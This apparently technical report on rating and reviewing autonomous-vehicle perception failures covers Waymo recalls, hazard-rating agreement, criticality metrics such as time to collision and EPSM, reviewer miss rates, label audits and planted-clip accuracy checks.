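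A reviewer's form should therefore record the two labels, the distance, the speeds and whether the object was in the car's path. Someone else can then check the rating or redo it when the severity criteria change.

### A utility pole and a towed pickup

Two Waymo recalls in 2024 involved errors that do not appear in a table of class pairs. On May 21, an empty robotaxi in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision could happen only under four conditions:

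- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The software had detected something, since it gave the object a score. The filing doesn't define the score or explain why it was low, but the name suggests that it estimates how much damage a collision would do. If so, the software had rated severity itself and got it wrong. A reviewer checking for missed objects might have found no error. If a company used such scores to choose clips for review, this failure would have ranked near the bottom.

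The last condition would have made the problem harder to find, because the robotaxi could have avoided the pole while steering around a parked car or bin beside it. Waymo changed the software and the map, and the recall covered 672 vehicles.

In the other case, on December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in a shared turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company's software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move. A robotaxi struck the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

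Waymo rated the severity as low and the situation as exceptionally rare. On the ISO scales, a generous rating might be S1, E1 and C3, for a total of 5, which falls within QM. But the two collisions show that calling a situation rare can understate the risk. Any robotaxi with that software could make the same error, so one unusual tow truck put every Waymo car it met at risk of a collision.

Waymo discussed the collisions five times with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's Safety Board then decided that their "unique characteristics" warranted a recall of software used in 444 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), the letter acknowledging the recall, states that inaccurate predictions increase the risk of a crash but gives no severity rating. A low rating may affect how quickly a company acts, but it does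 not determine whether the failure is a safety defect.

### How far experts agree

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experts would give the same hazard the same ISO 26262 rating. They divided 12 specialists into three groups and asked them to rate two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one, the pod travelled into a pedestrian or cyclist. In the other, it braked for no reason. Each group discussed both hazards in four rounds of 25 minutes. The researchers changed the groups' membership after the first and third rounds, and before the third round they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. The table shows how many levels separated the highest and lowest ASIL:

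| Round | Rules | Travelling into a person | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | No | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 0 |

Without rules, one group in the second round decided that driving into a person needed only ordinary quality management, while the other two chose level C. With the rules, the groups all agreed on a level only once, when they gave needless braking level A in the last round, and even then they disagreed about its severity. Different ratings can add up to the same level, so agreement on the level may hide disagreement about the hazard.

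In some respects the rules reduced agreement. All three groups had rated travelling into a person as S3 in the second round, but two switched to S2 once they had the rules. Disagreement about controllability increased for both hazards. The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the groups disagreed about exposure as well. No comparison group continued without rules, so practice and repeated discussion may explain some of the agreement at the end.

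The groups blamed differences in experience, training and culture. They also made different assumptions about details the rules left out, such as the type of collision. Some of the rules look doubtful. With strong brakes and less than a second to impact, a pod travelling below 11 km/h was rated C2, while one travelling at 11 to 16 km/h was rated C1, which means easier to control. The researchers had told participants not to question whether the rules were valid, so participants could agree on a wrong rating by following a bad rule.

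Two studies outside driving suggest that the wording of the question makes a large difference to how well raters agree. In *Farsight* (2024), raters judged possible harms from AI applications by how strongly they agreed that "this harm is severe". Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated security threats to a payment system by answering 21 narrower questions about each threat. The researchers calculated a severity band from the answers, and it matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the subjects and measures differ, and matching one person's ratings doesn't prove those ratings right. But people probably agree more easily on specific facts than on whether something is "severe".

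A newer study of car hazards, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found high agreement. After training on definitions and difficult examples, pairs of safety engineers independently reviewed 3,000 industrial hazard analyses. They agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements. Their task was easier than the 2017 one because they were checking existing analyses of a single malfunction (unintended acceleration or drive force). The 90% figure is also not corrected for chance agreement, and it covers written descriptions as well as ratings.

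Wu and colleagues then gave the cases to nine large language models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts each class equally, the best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.216 for controllability and 0.261 for the final ASIL. A few simple rules based on speed and position did better on controllability than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more likely to underrate hazards, with the share of level A, B and C cases they wrongly marked as QM rising from 14.9% to 41.0%.

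In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts chose C1 because the driver had room to avoid her, and together with E4 and S3 this gives level B. A model's rating was C3, and therefore level D, which Wu and colleagues count as an error. But the practice of rating every hazard C3 when a car has no driver would also give level D.

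## Calculating severity from speed, distance and the planned path

A criticality metric is a number, calculated from recorded speeds and distances, that estimates how urgent or demanding a traffic situation is. Software calculates the same value every time from the same recording, whereas two experts may rate the same near miss differently. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers and companies don't agree on what "criticality" means, and defines it as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. Most metrics capture only part of that risk, so they can consistently misjudge how severe a situation is.

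### What an average detection score leaves out

Engineers usually grade an object detector by its precision and its catch rate, which are often combined into average precision, the average of precision over every catch rate the detector can reach. A detector that finds nine cars out of ten has a catch rate of 90%, whichever car it missed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, by Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, contrasts a parked car 50 metres away in an adjacent lane with a car 10 metres straight ahead on a collision course. Missing either car lowers the detector's score by the same amount, because the formula counts objects regardless of where they are.

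Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, showed that mean average precision can also stay perfect while the driving gets worse. They gave a planner the correct objects, added errors and let it drive in simulation. As they increased the detector's delay, or rotated the objects further from their true heading, the driving score dropped but mean average precision stayed at 100. Delay matters because the positions of objects relative to the car change in the meantime. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, an object is 7.5 metres nearer after half a second.

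Their alternative score penalises overestimating an object's distance more than underestimating it, because a car that underestimates the distance will usually just stop early. In one example, placing an object 0.75 metres too far away scores 0, while placing it 0.75 metres too near scores 0.75. The score suits a search for possible collisions, but it understates the harm from needless braking.

### Time to collision

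The most widely used criticality metric is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a parked car 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.3 seconds. Analysts usually call an object critical if its time to collision is below a threshold. Published thresholds vary between 1 and 4 seconds, according to *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025).

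Time to collision fails as a metric when two cars travel at the same speed. If one follows another at 30 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes hard and the rear car brakes equally hard 0.3 seconds later, the rear car would need a gap of at least 9 metres to avoid hitting it.

Westhofen and colleagues explain that at junctions the metric is often infinite even when the vehicles' paths cross, because a simple forecast predicts a collision only if both reach the same point at the same moment. An alternative, post-encroachment time, measures the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other entering it. This could also be misleading for the cyclist who braked for a robotaxi running a red light, because stopping delayed her arrival at the crossing point, which lengthens the measured time and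 makes the event look safer.

Time to collision also doesn't measure how hard a collision is to avoid. A stationary object 2 seconds away is 10 metres ahead at 5 m/s and 60 metres ahead at 30 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking, the slower car has to brake at 1.5 m/s² and the faster one at 8.8 m/s², which is close to the limit of its tyres' grip.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 159 simulated scenarios that ended in a crash. Time to collision flagged the other vehicle or person at least once in 98% of the scenarios, but in only 17% to 35% of the frames, depending on the threshold. Leaving some frames unflagged may be reasonable, since an object can be harmless several seconds before a crash. Two other metrics flagged the object in about 98% of frames, but their advantage doesn't hold in ordinary traffic.

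Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, did this with 5.5 million labelled objects from the same simulated collection. One of the two metrics, time to accident, caught 97% of critical objects, but only 8% of the objects it flagged were critical. The other, time to collision, caught only 8% of critical objects and 3% of critical pedestrians, but 99% of the objects it flagged were critical. A classifier trained on the objects' positions, speeds and types caught 94% of critical objects, and 93% of the objects it flagged were critical.

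That result is less impressive than it sounds. No standard definition of a critical object exists, so the researchers labeled objects using rules based on other metrics and on where each object could move, and the classifier learned to reproduce those rules. The researchers also chose its decision threshold on the test data, which tends to inflate the score.

### How hard the car would have to brake or steer

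Kaul and colleagues instead calculate the effort needed to avoid a collision. For a missed object, the measure is the peak braking it demands. Let v be the closing speed, R the distance and t the delay before the brakes act. The car closes by v × t during the delay, and has the rest of the distance to match the object's speed:

braking = v² ÷ (2 × (R − v × t))

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a stationary object 20 metres ahead, this gives 225 ÷ (2 × 15.5) = 7.3 m/s². The full version also allows for the object speeding up or slowing down. The software repeats the calculation for every frame in which the detector missed the object, keeps the highest value and caps it at 10 m/s².

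The braking required depends heavily on speed and delay. At 10 m/s, the car has to brake at only 2.9 m/s² for the same object. At 15 m/s with a one-second delay, like the pause in Uber's software, it would have to brake at 22.5 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve.

A phantom's severity is its lost speed, which is the average braking it requires multiplied by how long it lasts. A phantom that requires an average of 3.2 m/s² for 2 seconds has a lost speed of 6.4 m/s, or 23 km/h. A phantom that requires only weak braking can still score highly if it lasts long enough. In one recording, a phantom stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds and never required more than 1.6 m/s², but the lost speed came to 7.2 m/s.

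The third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. Two cars 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres, including a safety margin of half a metre. If the missed car is straight ahead and 1.33 seconds away, the 0.3-second delay leaves 1.03 seconds to move 2.3 metres sideways. That takes an acceleration of 2 × 2.3 ÷ 1.03², or 4.3 m/s².

Kaul and colleagues sort the results into four bands:

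| Band | Time to collision (s) | Peak braking (m/s²) | Lost speed (m/s) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Over 3 | Under 2 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Moderate | 2–3 | 2–4 | 1–2.5 | 1–2 |
| Critical | 1–2 | 4–6 | 2.5–5 | 2–4 |
| Imminent | Under 1 | Over 6 | Over 5 | Over 4 |

The missed car 20 metres ahead is in the top band for both braking and steering, but one band lower for time to collision. Unlike the injury classes that human raters use, the bands describe how hard a collision is to avoid, so a missed pedestrian and a missed lorry can get the same score.

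The braking formula has no term for sideways position. If the stationary car's centre were 2 metres to one side, the two cars would pass with 20 centimetres to spare, but the formula would still give 7.3 m/s². The method therefore needs a separate filter to identify the objects the car could hit.

### Most of the missed cars rated critical were off the path

Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Depending on the system and type of error, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the critical thresholds, so a company could leave most errors until later. The errors above the thresholds were less informative, because about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes never came within 1.75 metres sideways of the vehicle's path. The median sideways distance was over 20 metres.

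The collision filter caused this. It works out the area each vehicle could reach by braking, accelerating or swerving within set limits, and it passes any pair whose areas overlap within five seconds. The limit for sideways acceleration is 2 m/s², which allows a shift of ½ × 2 × 5² = 25 metres in five seconds. Two cars 50 metres apart sideways can therefore pass the filter, because each could swerve 25 metres towards the other. The braking formula then scores the missed car as if it were straight ahead.

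A stricter filter predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether their outlines overlap. These are the nuScenes results for all three systems together:

| Filter | Missed objects scored | Critical or imminent | Phantoms scored | Critical or imminent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere each vehicle could go | 12,446 | 2,946 | 107,937 | 12,562 |
| One predicted path | 303 | 47 | 1,465 | 99 |

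At two minutes each, a reviewer would need 98 hours to check the 2,946 missed objects and about an hour and a half to check the 47 that the stricter filter kept. But the shorter list probably leaves out too much. The first filter's list included 2,379 missed cars. If a tenth of them were on the path, that would be about 240 cars, five times as many as the stricter filter kept across all vehicle types. Some of the 240 may have been harmless, but a single predicted path doesn't account for a driver who suddenly changes lanes.

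The braking and steering scores together don't always show which missed car matters most. In one nuScenes scene, a system missed a car ahead in its own lane and two others on the opposite side of the road. All three had braking scores at the cap of 10 m/s² and steering scores in the "safe" band. A reviewer who sorted by braking would rank them equally, and one who set aside every error with a low steering score would overlook the car in the lane.

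A person watching the clip could tell them apart at once, and so could software with a map of the lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommended a map-based filter but did not test one. It would need to include people who might enter the lane as well as those already in it. The woman in Tempe approached from the side, away from any crosswalk, and a filter that covered only the car's lane and marked crossings could have left her out until very late.

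The effort scores are also useful for comparing detectors. On nuScenes, a system called AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, 36,239 against 40,172, but they lasted longer or required more braking. Their effort scores totalled 60,242 m/s, compared with 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint. On Argoverse 2 the order was reversed. All the systems used the same confidence cut-off of 0.1, which may suit one detector better than another, so neither result shows which is safer.

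These totals do not predict how much speed a car would lose. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s, several times faster than any robotaxi drives, because the recorded car did not slow down for it and the software kept adding the same demand for braking frame after frame. The definition of a miss is also rather arbitrary. The limit for a match is 2 metres, so detecting a real car 2.1 metres from its true position counts as both a miss and a phantom.

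### How an error changes the planned path

Another approach is to run a planner twice, once with the correct objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the two plans. A missed car that doesn't change the plan gets a low score without a separate collision filter.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car would go next. Given a set of objects, the network assigns a probability to each small square of road at each quarter-second over the next four seconds. The metric, PKL, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

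difference = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability with the correct objects and q is the probability with the detected ones. The sum covers every square and every moment. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only outcomes are stopping and not stopping, and that the network gives a 90% chance of stopping when it has the correct objects but 10% when the detector misses the car ahead. The difference is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If missing a parked car leaves the chance of stopping at 90%, the difference is 0.

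Philion and colleagues then asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and a standard detection score disagreed. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. This is good evidence that PKL fits ordinary intuition better than the standard score does, but weaker evidence about danger, since the workers had no special training and some comments suggested they had misunderstood the task. One worker wrote that the car "runs into an object", although the pictures showed only detection errors.

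*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and average precision gave broadly similar results but differed at junctions, at high speeds, in heavy traffic, and in rain and at night. For one detector, the average PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, although average precision was almost the same. Detection errors do little to change the plan of a waiting car. The network also wasn't given the car's route, so at a junction it might not be able to predict whether the car would turn left or right, and an object that mattered for only one of these turns could get the wrong score.

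An error can also be serious even if the planned path stays the same. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore compares the costs that a planner assigns to its options as well as the path it chooses. In one example, phantom objects near the car greatly changed those costs but hardly affected the path, so PKL rated the error as minor. PKL could similarly have underrated the utility pole error in Phoenix if the robotaxi had already been steering around a car parked beside the pole.

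The planner may have blind spots too. In Tempe, Uber's software at one point forecast that the woman would travel up the next lane. Removing her from the scene at that moment would probably have left the plan unchanged, so a metric based on that planner would have rated failing to detect her as harmless. A company should run the comparison with more than one planner, or have people check low-scoring errors when someone was close to the car.

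*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner to find where a missed object would matter. The software inserts an imaginary object at one position after another and records where it would change the car's action. It then examines those parts of the image at higher resolution, along with any detected objects that the current action depends on. The second check is necessary because a falsely detected object may already be making the car brake as hard as it can, in which case no imaginary object could change the action.

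On three driving datasets, the method chose the same action as a high-resolution detector on about 98% of frames, while processing about a quarter as many pixels. Pham Cong and colleagues also prove that the actions match exactly for certain planners, such as one that brakes for whichever object requires the hardest braking. The proof requires the detector to give the same results on part of an image as on the whole, which is only approximately true in practice. The proof also guarantees only a match with the high-resolution detector, so if the method and that detector both miss a pedestrian, they choose the same wrong action.

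The method is meant for use inside the car, but the same map of sensitive positions could help reviewers find missed objects. They could start with the places where an object would have made the car brake, instead of searching the whole scene.

### One score for objects and lanes

A car can detect every vehicle correctly and still be in danger if it mistakes the position of its lane. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines object and lane errors in a score from 0 (worst) to 1. It builds on an earlier score from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020), which left out lanes. The earlier score lowered a frame's result according to the likely impact of hitting a missed object, down to zero if a death was probable.

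EPSM works in several steps:

1. Rate each object's urgency from 0 to 1, using time to collision, how close it will pass and whether it could hit the car from behind. A nearby pedestrian automatically gets 1.
2. Estimate the severity of a collision from 0 to 1, using speed, the type of road user and statistics from real crashes.
3. Multiply the two, and combine the results into an object score in which the worst case counts 16 times and the second worst four times.
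4. Score the detected lane by its length, its sideways error and the danger of straying into oncoming traffic.
5. Combine the object and lane scores so that the worse one dominates, then adjust the result if a missed object lies in the detected lane.

The fifth step uses a power mean. If the object score is 0.04 and the lane score is 1, the power mean is 0.16, which falls in the lowest class, "high risk of fatality". A plain average would be 0.52, in the middle of the scale.

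For a pedestrian aged A hit at V km/h, the model calculates the odds of death as e^(−8.0941 + 0.0012V² + 0.0525A). The woman in Tempe was 49 and was hit at 39 mph (63 km/h), which gives a 31% chance of death. The model for serious injury gives 97%. EPSM reserves its highest severity range, 0.8 to 1, for collisions with at least a 50% chance of death, so hers would fall just below it, at 0.78. A company that reviewed only the highest range would therefore leave out collisions like hers.

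In one simulated crash, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1, the usual combination of precision and catch rate, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The score fell as designed, because its formula includes urgency. Gamerdinger and colleagues used simulated sensors in all their tests, so the results don't show how well the score would predict danger with a real detector.

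EPSM also doesn't cover traffic signals. A robotaxi that detected every vehicle and lane correctly but read a red light as green could get a perfect score as it entered the junction.

### Why a good score can't certify a car

Each of these metrics can usefully rank known errors. Time to collision identifies urgent cases when one car is closing on another, the effort scores rank misses and phantoms by the manoeuvre they require, and planner-based metrics identify errors that would change what the car does. EPSM can rank whole frames or compare perception systems. None of them measures how often a complete car will cause harm. Kaul and colleagues recommend theirs for screening and finding failures, not for certification, and Gamerdinger and colleagues state that EPSM cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

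Nearly all of these calculations also need a correct record of the scene to compare with the detector's output. For its own fleet's driving, a company must produce this record using human labellers, slower software or both. If that software shares the car's blind spot, the error won't appear in the metrics, even if the car nearly hit someone.

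## Measuring how reliable human and automated reviewers are

A company relies on human reviewers to say which clips show real failures, how severe those failures were and which objects were in the scene. Reviewers also make mistakes, some of them systematic. Before trusting a failure rate, the company has to measure how often its reviewers, and any software it trains to imitate them, are wrong and in which kinds of clip.

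### People miss more when there is less to find

In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) asked 16 licensed drivers to watch dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and report whether each showed a hazard that needed a response. The hazards included braking vehicles, pedestrians and animals. Each driver did two sessions on different days. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips (50%) in one session and 20 of 500 (4%) in the other. After every answer, the screen showed "correct" or "incorrect".

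People missed 18.2% of the hazards when they were common and 39.7% when they were rare. They also raised fewer false alarms when hazards were rare, on 1.4% of safe clips instead of 8.6%. Two measures help to explain this pattern, where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

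Sensitivity did not differ significantly between common hazards (2.3) and rare ones (2.5), but the threshold for reporting a hazard rose from 0.2 to 1.0 when hazards were rare. People could still tell hazards from safe clips, but they needed stronger evidence before they reported one.

Further experiments, each with new participants, changed the feedback or the share of clips with hazards:

| Experiment | Share of clips with hazards | Missed when more common | Missed when rarer |
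|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 50% or 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback after clips | 50% or 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback only after a miss | 50% or 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Chance to correct each answer | 50% or 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Feedback after every clip | 10% or 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

Rarity made no significant difference when people got no feedback after each clip. With feedback on every clip, people probably learn that "no hazard" is nearly always right. A fleet reviewer whose flagged clips keep turning out to be false alarms may learn the same thing. In the experiment with 1% hazards, half the participants read a warning about the effect that ended "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it", but they did no better than the rest. Each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so the 56.9% is a rough figure.

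Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the same answers with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. In the first experiment, people missed even the most dangerous hazards more often when they were rare. Rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter, where people missed at least twice as many hazards when they were rare. When people could correct their answers, the increase for the most dangerous quarter was only 6 points and not statistically significant, so some of the misses may have been accidental responses.

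Fleet reviewers can replay a clip, so they probably miss fewer failures than people who see it for a third of a second, though the extra time helps only if they use it. Professionals who search still images also miss targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that nothing is there.

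In the earlier example of tiered review, about 1.6% of the clips that reached the first tier showed real failures, as did 6% at the second tier and 25% at the third. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, so first-tier reviewers work in the conditions where misses are most likely.

The rarity of failures also reduces the benefit of a loose filter. In the earlier comparison, the strict filter flagged 50 real failures among 100 clips and the looser one 95 among 2,000. If reviewers missed failures at the rates in the first experiment, they would find about 41 with the strict filter and 57 with the looser one. They would still find more with the looser filter, but only 16 more instead of 45.

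### Fatigue, hindsight and missing views

Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) said that tired annotators and unclear requirements were among the causes of incomplete labels. They also described projects where annotators kept repeating the same errors because they got no feedback. Interviews can't measure how many errors fatigue causes, but a company could estimate this by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift.

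Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A reviewer might judge the robotaxi in the earlier red-light near miss less harshly than if it had hit the cyclist, even though the car did the same thing in both cases.

Seeing what happened next can also reveal to reviewers that there was a hazard. Kosovicheva and colleagues ended each hazard clip just before the driver reacted, so that braking or swerving would not alert viewers. Fleet clips usually include the car's reaction, so reviewers are likely to do best on clips where the car braked hard and worst on clips where it drove on because it had detected nothing. Blind spots are more likely to be in the second group.

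The raters for *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's dataset of rare driving, watch a whole 20-second scene and can step forward to see how other road users moved. This helps them check whether a proposed path would lead to a collision, but a driver would not have had that information when choosing the path. A company could stop the clip at the moment of decision, record the reviewer's judgement, then play the rest and ask again. The difference between the two answers would show how much hindsight changes the reviewer's judgement.

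Sometimes the recording doesn't contain the answer. A van may hide a pedestrian, or a single frame may not show whether a car is moving. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) pairs each of 20,151 questions about driving scenes with two sets of images. One set contains enough evidence to answer, and the other leaves out something essential, so the model should decline. The best model without extra training answered 67% of questions correctly when it had enough evidence. That fell to 22% when it also had to decline with the incomplete set and locate all the relevant evidence.

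This test used models, but a company could give the same pairs to its human reviewers. The review form should also have a "can't tell" option. Otherwise, a reviewer whose view is blocked may choose "no failure", which would lower the measured failure rate.

### What audits of driving labels have found

The labels that most criticality metrics depend on can also be wrong. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) audited labels that leading commercial vendors had produced for two driving datasets. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes in the public dataset, which came from Lyft.

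The researchers built a tool to guide the search. It runs a detector over the recording, keeps objects that the detector followed over time but nobody labelled, and ranks them by how plausible their size and speed are. An expert then checks the top of the list. The researchers also searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects. The tool had ranked 18 of them (75%) among its top suggestions.

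The tool also found a motorcycle that both the vendor's labellers and the company's own auditors had missed. The motorcycle was close to the car, and other vehicles had hidden it for all but a fraction of a second. But the tool can't find an object that its detector also misses.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used image collections, including two of street scenes. People marked every object they could find, and others added any that were missing. Further annotators drew the boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each object. Experts then checked a sample of images for anything still missing:

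| Collection | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure overstates how much the original labellers missed, because it includes areas they had deliberately marked "don't care". Most of the missing objects were also small or doubtful. Only 961 of the 22,710 objects that the new labels added to KITTI were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class probability of 80% or more. When *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) relabelled only KITTI's pedestrians, a check of 200 images found just 2 of 379 missing. *AutoVDC* (2025) checked KITTI's test images with a vision-language model and identified 39 wrong labels, including boxes around objects that were barely visible to the camera, if at all.

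If nobody labelled a motorcycle, a detector that finds it gets a false positive, while one that misses it loses nothing. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' scores but left their ranking largely the same. A company can therefore trust the ranking more than the scores.

To save time, companies often have a model draw the boxes around objects first and ask people to correct them. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested this with 120 people and images from KITTI. When the boxes were plain, people mostly adjusted ones that were already well placed and left those the model was most uncertain about largely untouched. Colouring the boxes by the model's uncertainty about their edges made people 7% faster and slightly more accurate.

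The colours helped because uncertainty was a good indicator of which boxes were wrong. They also made people less likely to change boxes the model was sure about, so they could lead reviewers to miss confident errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggesting a class label also made people more likely to choose it in some datasets, although the effect was weak or absent in KITTI.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

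Companies often check reviewers by measuring how well they agree. Suppose two reviewers separately watch the same 1,000 clips. The first flags 40 failures and the second flags 30, with 24 clips in common:

| | Second reviewer: failure | Second reviewer: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: failure | 24 | 16 |
| First reviewer: no failure | 6 | 954 |

They agree on 978 clips, or 97.8%, but most of that agreement comes from the many uneventful clips. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

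kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would flag 0.04 × 0.03 of the clips and both would pass 0.96 × 0.97, which gives a chance agreement of 93.2%. Kappa is then (0.978 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.67, which is respectable but much less impressive than the raw agreement of 97.8%.

Kappa doesn't measure accuracy. It would still be 0.67 if 20 of the 954 clips that both reviewers passed were real failures. In the automatic braking study, all three reviewers missed the same overlap, which kappa would have counted as agreement.

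The meaning of a reliability figure also depends on what was compared. For *nuReasoning*, one expert corrects labels proposed by software and a second expert audits the result. The paper reports how often people accepted the software's proposals, and warns that this rate measures neither the accuracy of the final labels nor the agreement between independent annotators.

### Planted clips

To measure accuracy, a company needs clips whose answers it already knows. It can hide them in the reviewers' ordinary work:

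1. Collect confirmed failures that the reviewers haven't seen. Some should come from outside reports or crash records, because failures that reviewers found may be the easy ones.
2. Add them to the first tier's queue without marking them.
3. Count how many get through every tier and end up confirmed.
4. Divide the measured failure rate by that share.
5. Tell reviewers which ones they missed.

If reviewers catch 170 of 200 planted failures, their catch rate is 85%, and the earlier estimate of 15.6 failures per million miles becomes 15.6 ÷ 0.85, or 18.4. With 200 clips, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 79% to 89%, which would put the corrected rate between 17.5 and 19.7. The uncertainty from having only five confirmed failures is much larger, and the company has to include both.

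The correction works only if the planted clips are as difficult as the real failures. Suppose 160 of the 200 planted clips were easy and 40 were hard, and reviewers caught 152 of the easy ones (95%) and 18 of the hard ones (45%). If half of the real failures are hard, reviewers catch 70% of real failures overall, and the corrected rate is 22.3. A company should therefore calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of failure.

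Planting clips also makes failures less rare. Adding 200 to a queue of 10,000 candidates, of which 1.6% are real failures, raises the share of failures to about 3.5%. Reviewers may then catch more than usual, so a one-week test could overstate their reliability. The simplest solution is to plant clips all the time, which also keeps reviewers in practice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was adding bursts of common targets with feedback. It also led to more false alarms, but later tiers can remove those.

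Reviewers may also do slightly better when they know someone is checking their work. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people missed slightly fewer targets when a camera was filming them. Companies could also test their remote assistants with planted questions, since one assistant gave a robotaxi in Austin a wrong answer.

### Double review and adjudication

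Planted clips can cover only the kinds of failure that a company already knows about. Blind double review uses ordinary clips instead:

1. Draw a random sample from everything sent to the first tier.
2. Have two reviewers judge each clip alone, without seeing each other's answers, the driving model's output or the reason the filter chose the clip.
3. Save both answers before any discussion.
4. Ask a third person, the adjudicator, to settle the disagreements using every camera view, the lidar and the map. The adjudicator shouldn't know who gave which answer, and should also check some clips on which the reviewers agreed.

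The reviewers should work separately because having two people search together, one of the seven attempts to reduce misses, didn't help. Separate answers also make it possible to estimate how many failures both people missed.

Suppose the adjudicator confirms all the failures in the table above. The second reviewer caught 24 of the first reviewer's 40, a catch rate of 60%. If that rate applies to all failures, the 30 that the second reviewer found are 60% of the total:

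total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 46 different failures, so about four have yet to be found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The calculation assumes that a failure the first reviewer misses is no harder than average for the second to spot. But if the sample also contains 20 failures that neither would notice, such as cyclists hidden in the only view on screen, the estimate is still 50 when the real total is 70. Such shared blind spots always make the estimate too low. The adjudicator may find some of these failures by checking clips that both reviewers passed. The company can then plant similar clips to measure how often its other reviewers miss these failures.

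### Scores that extend human ratings

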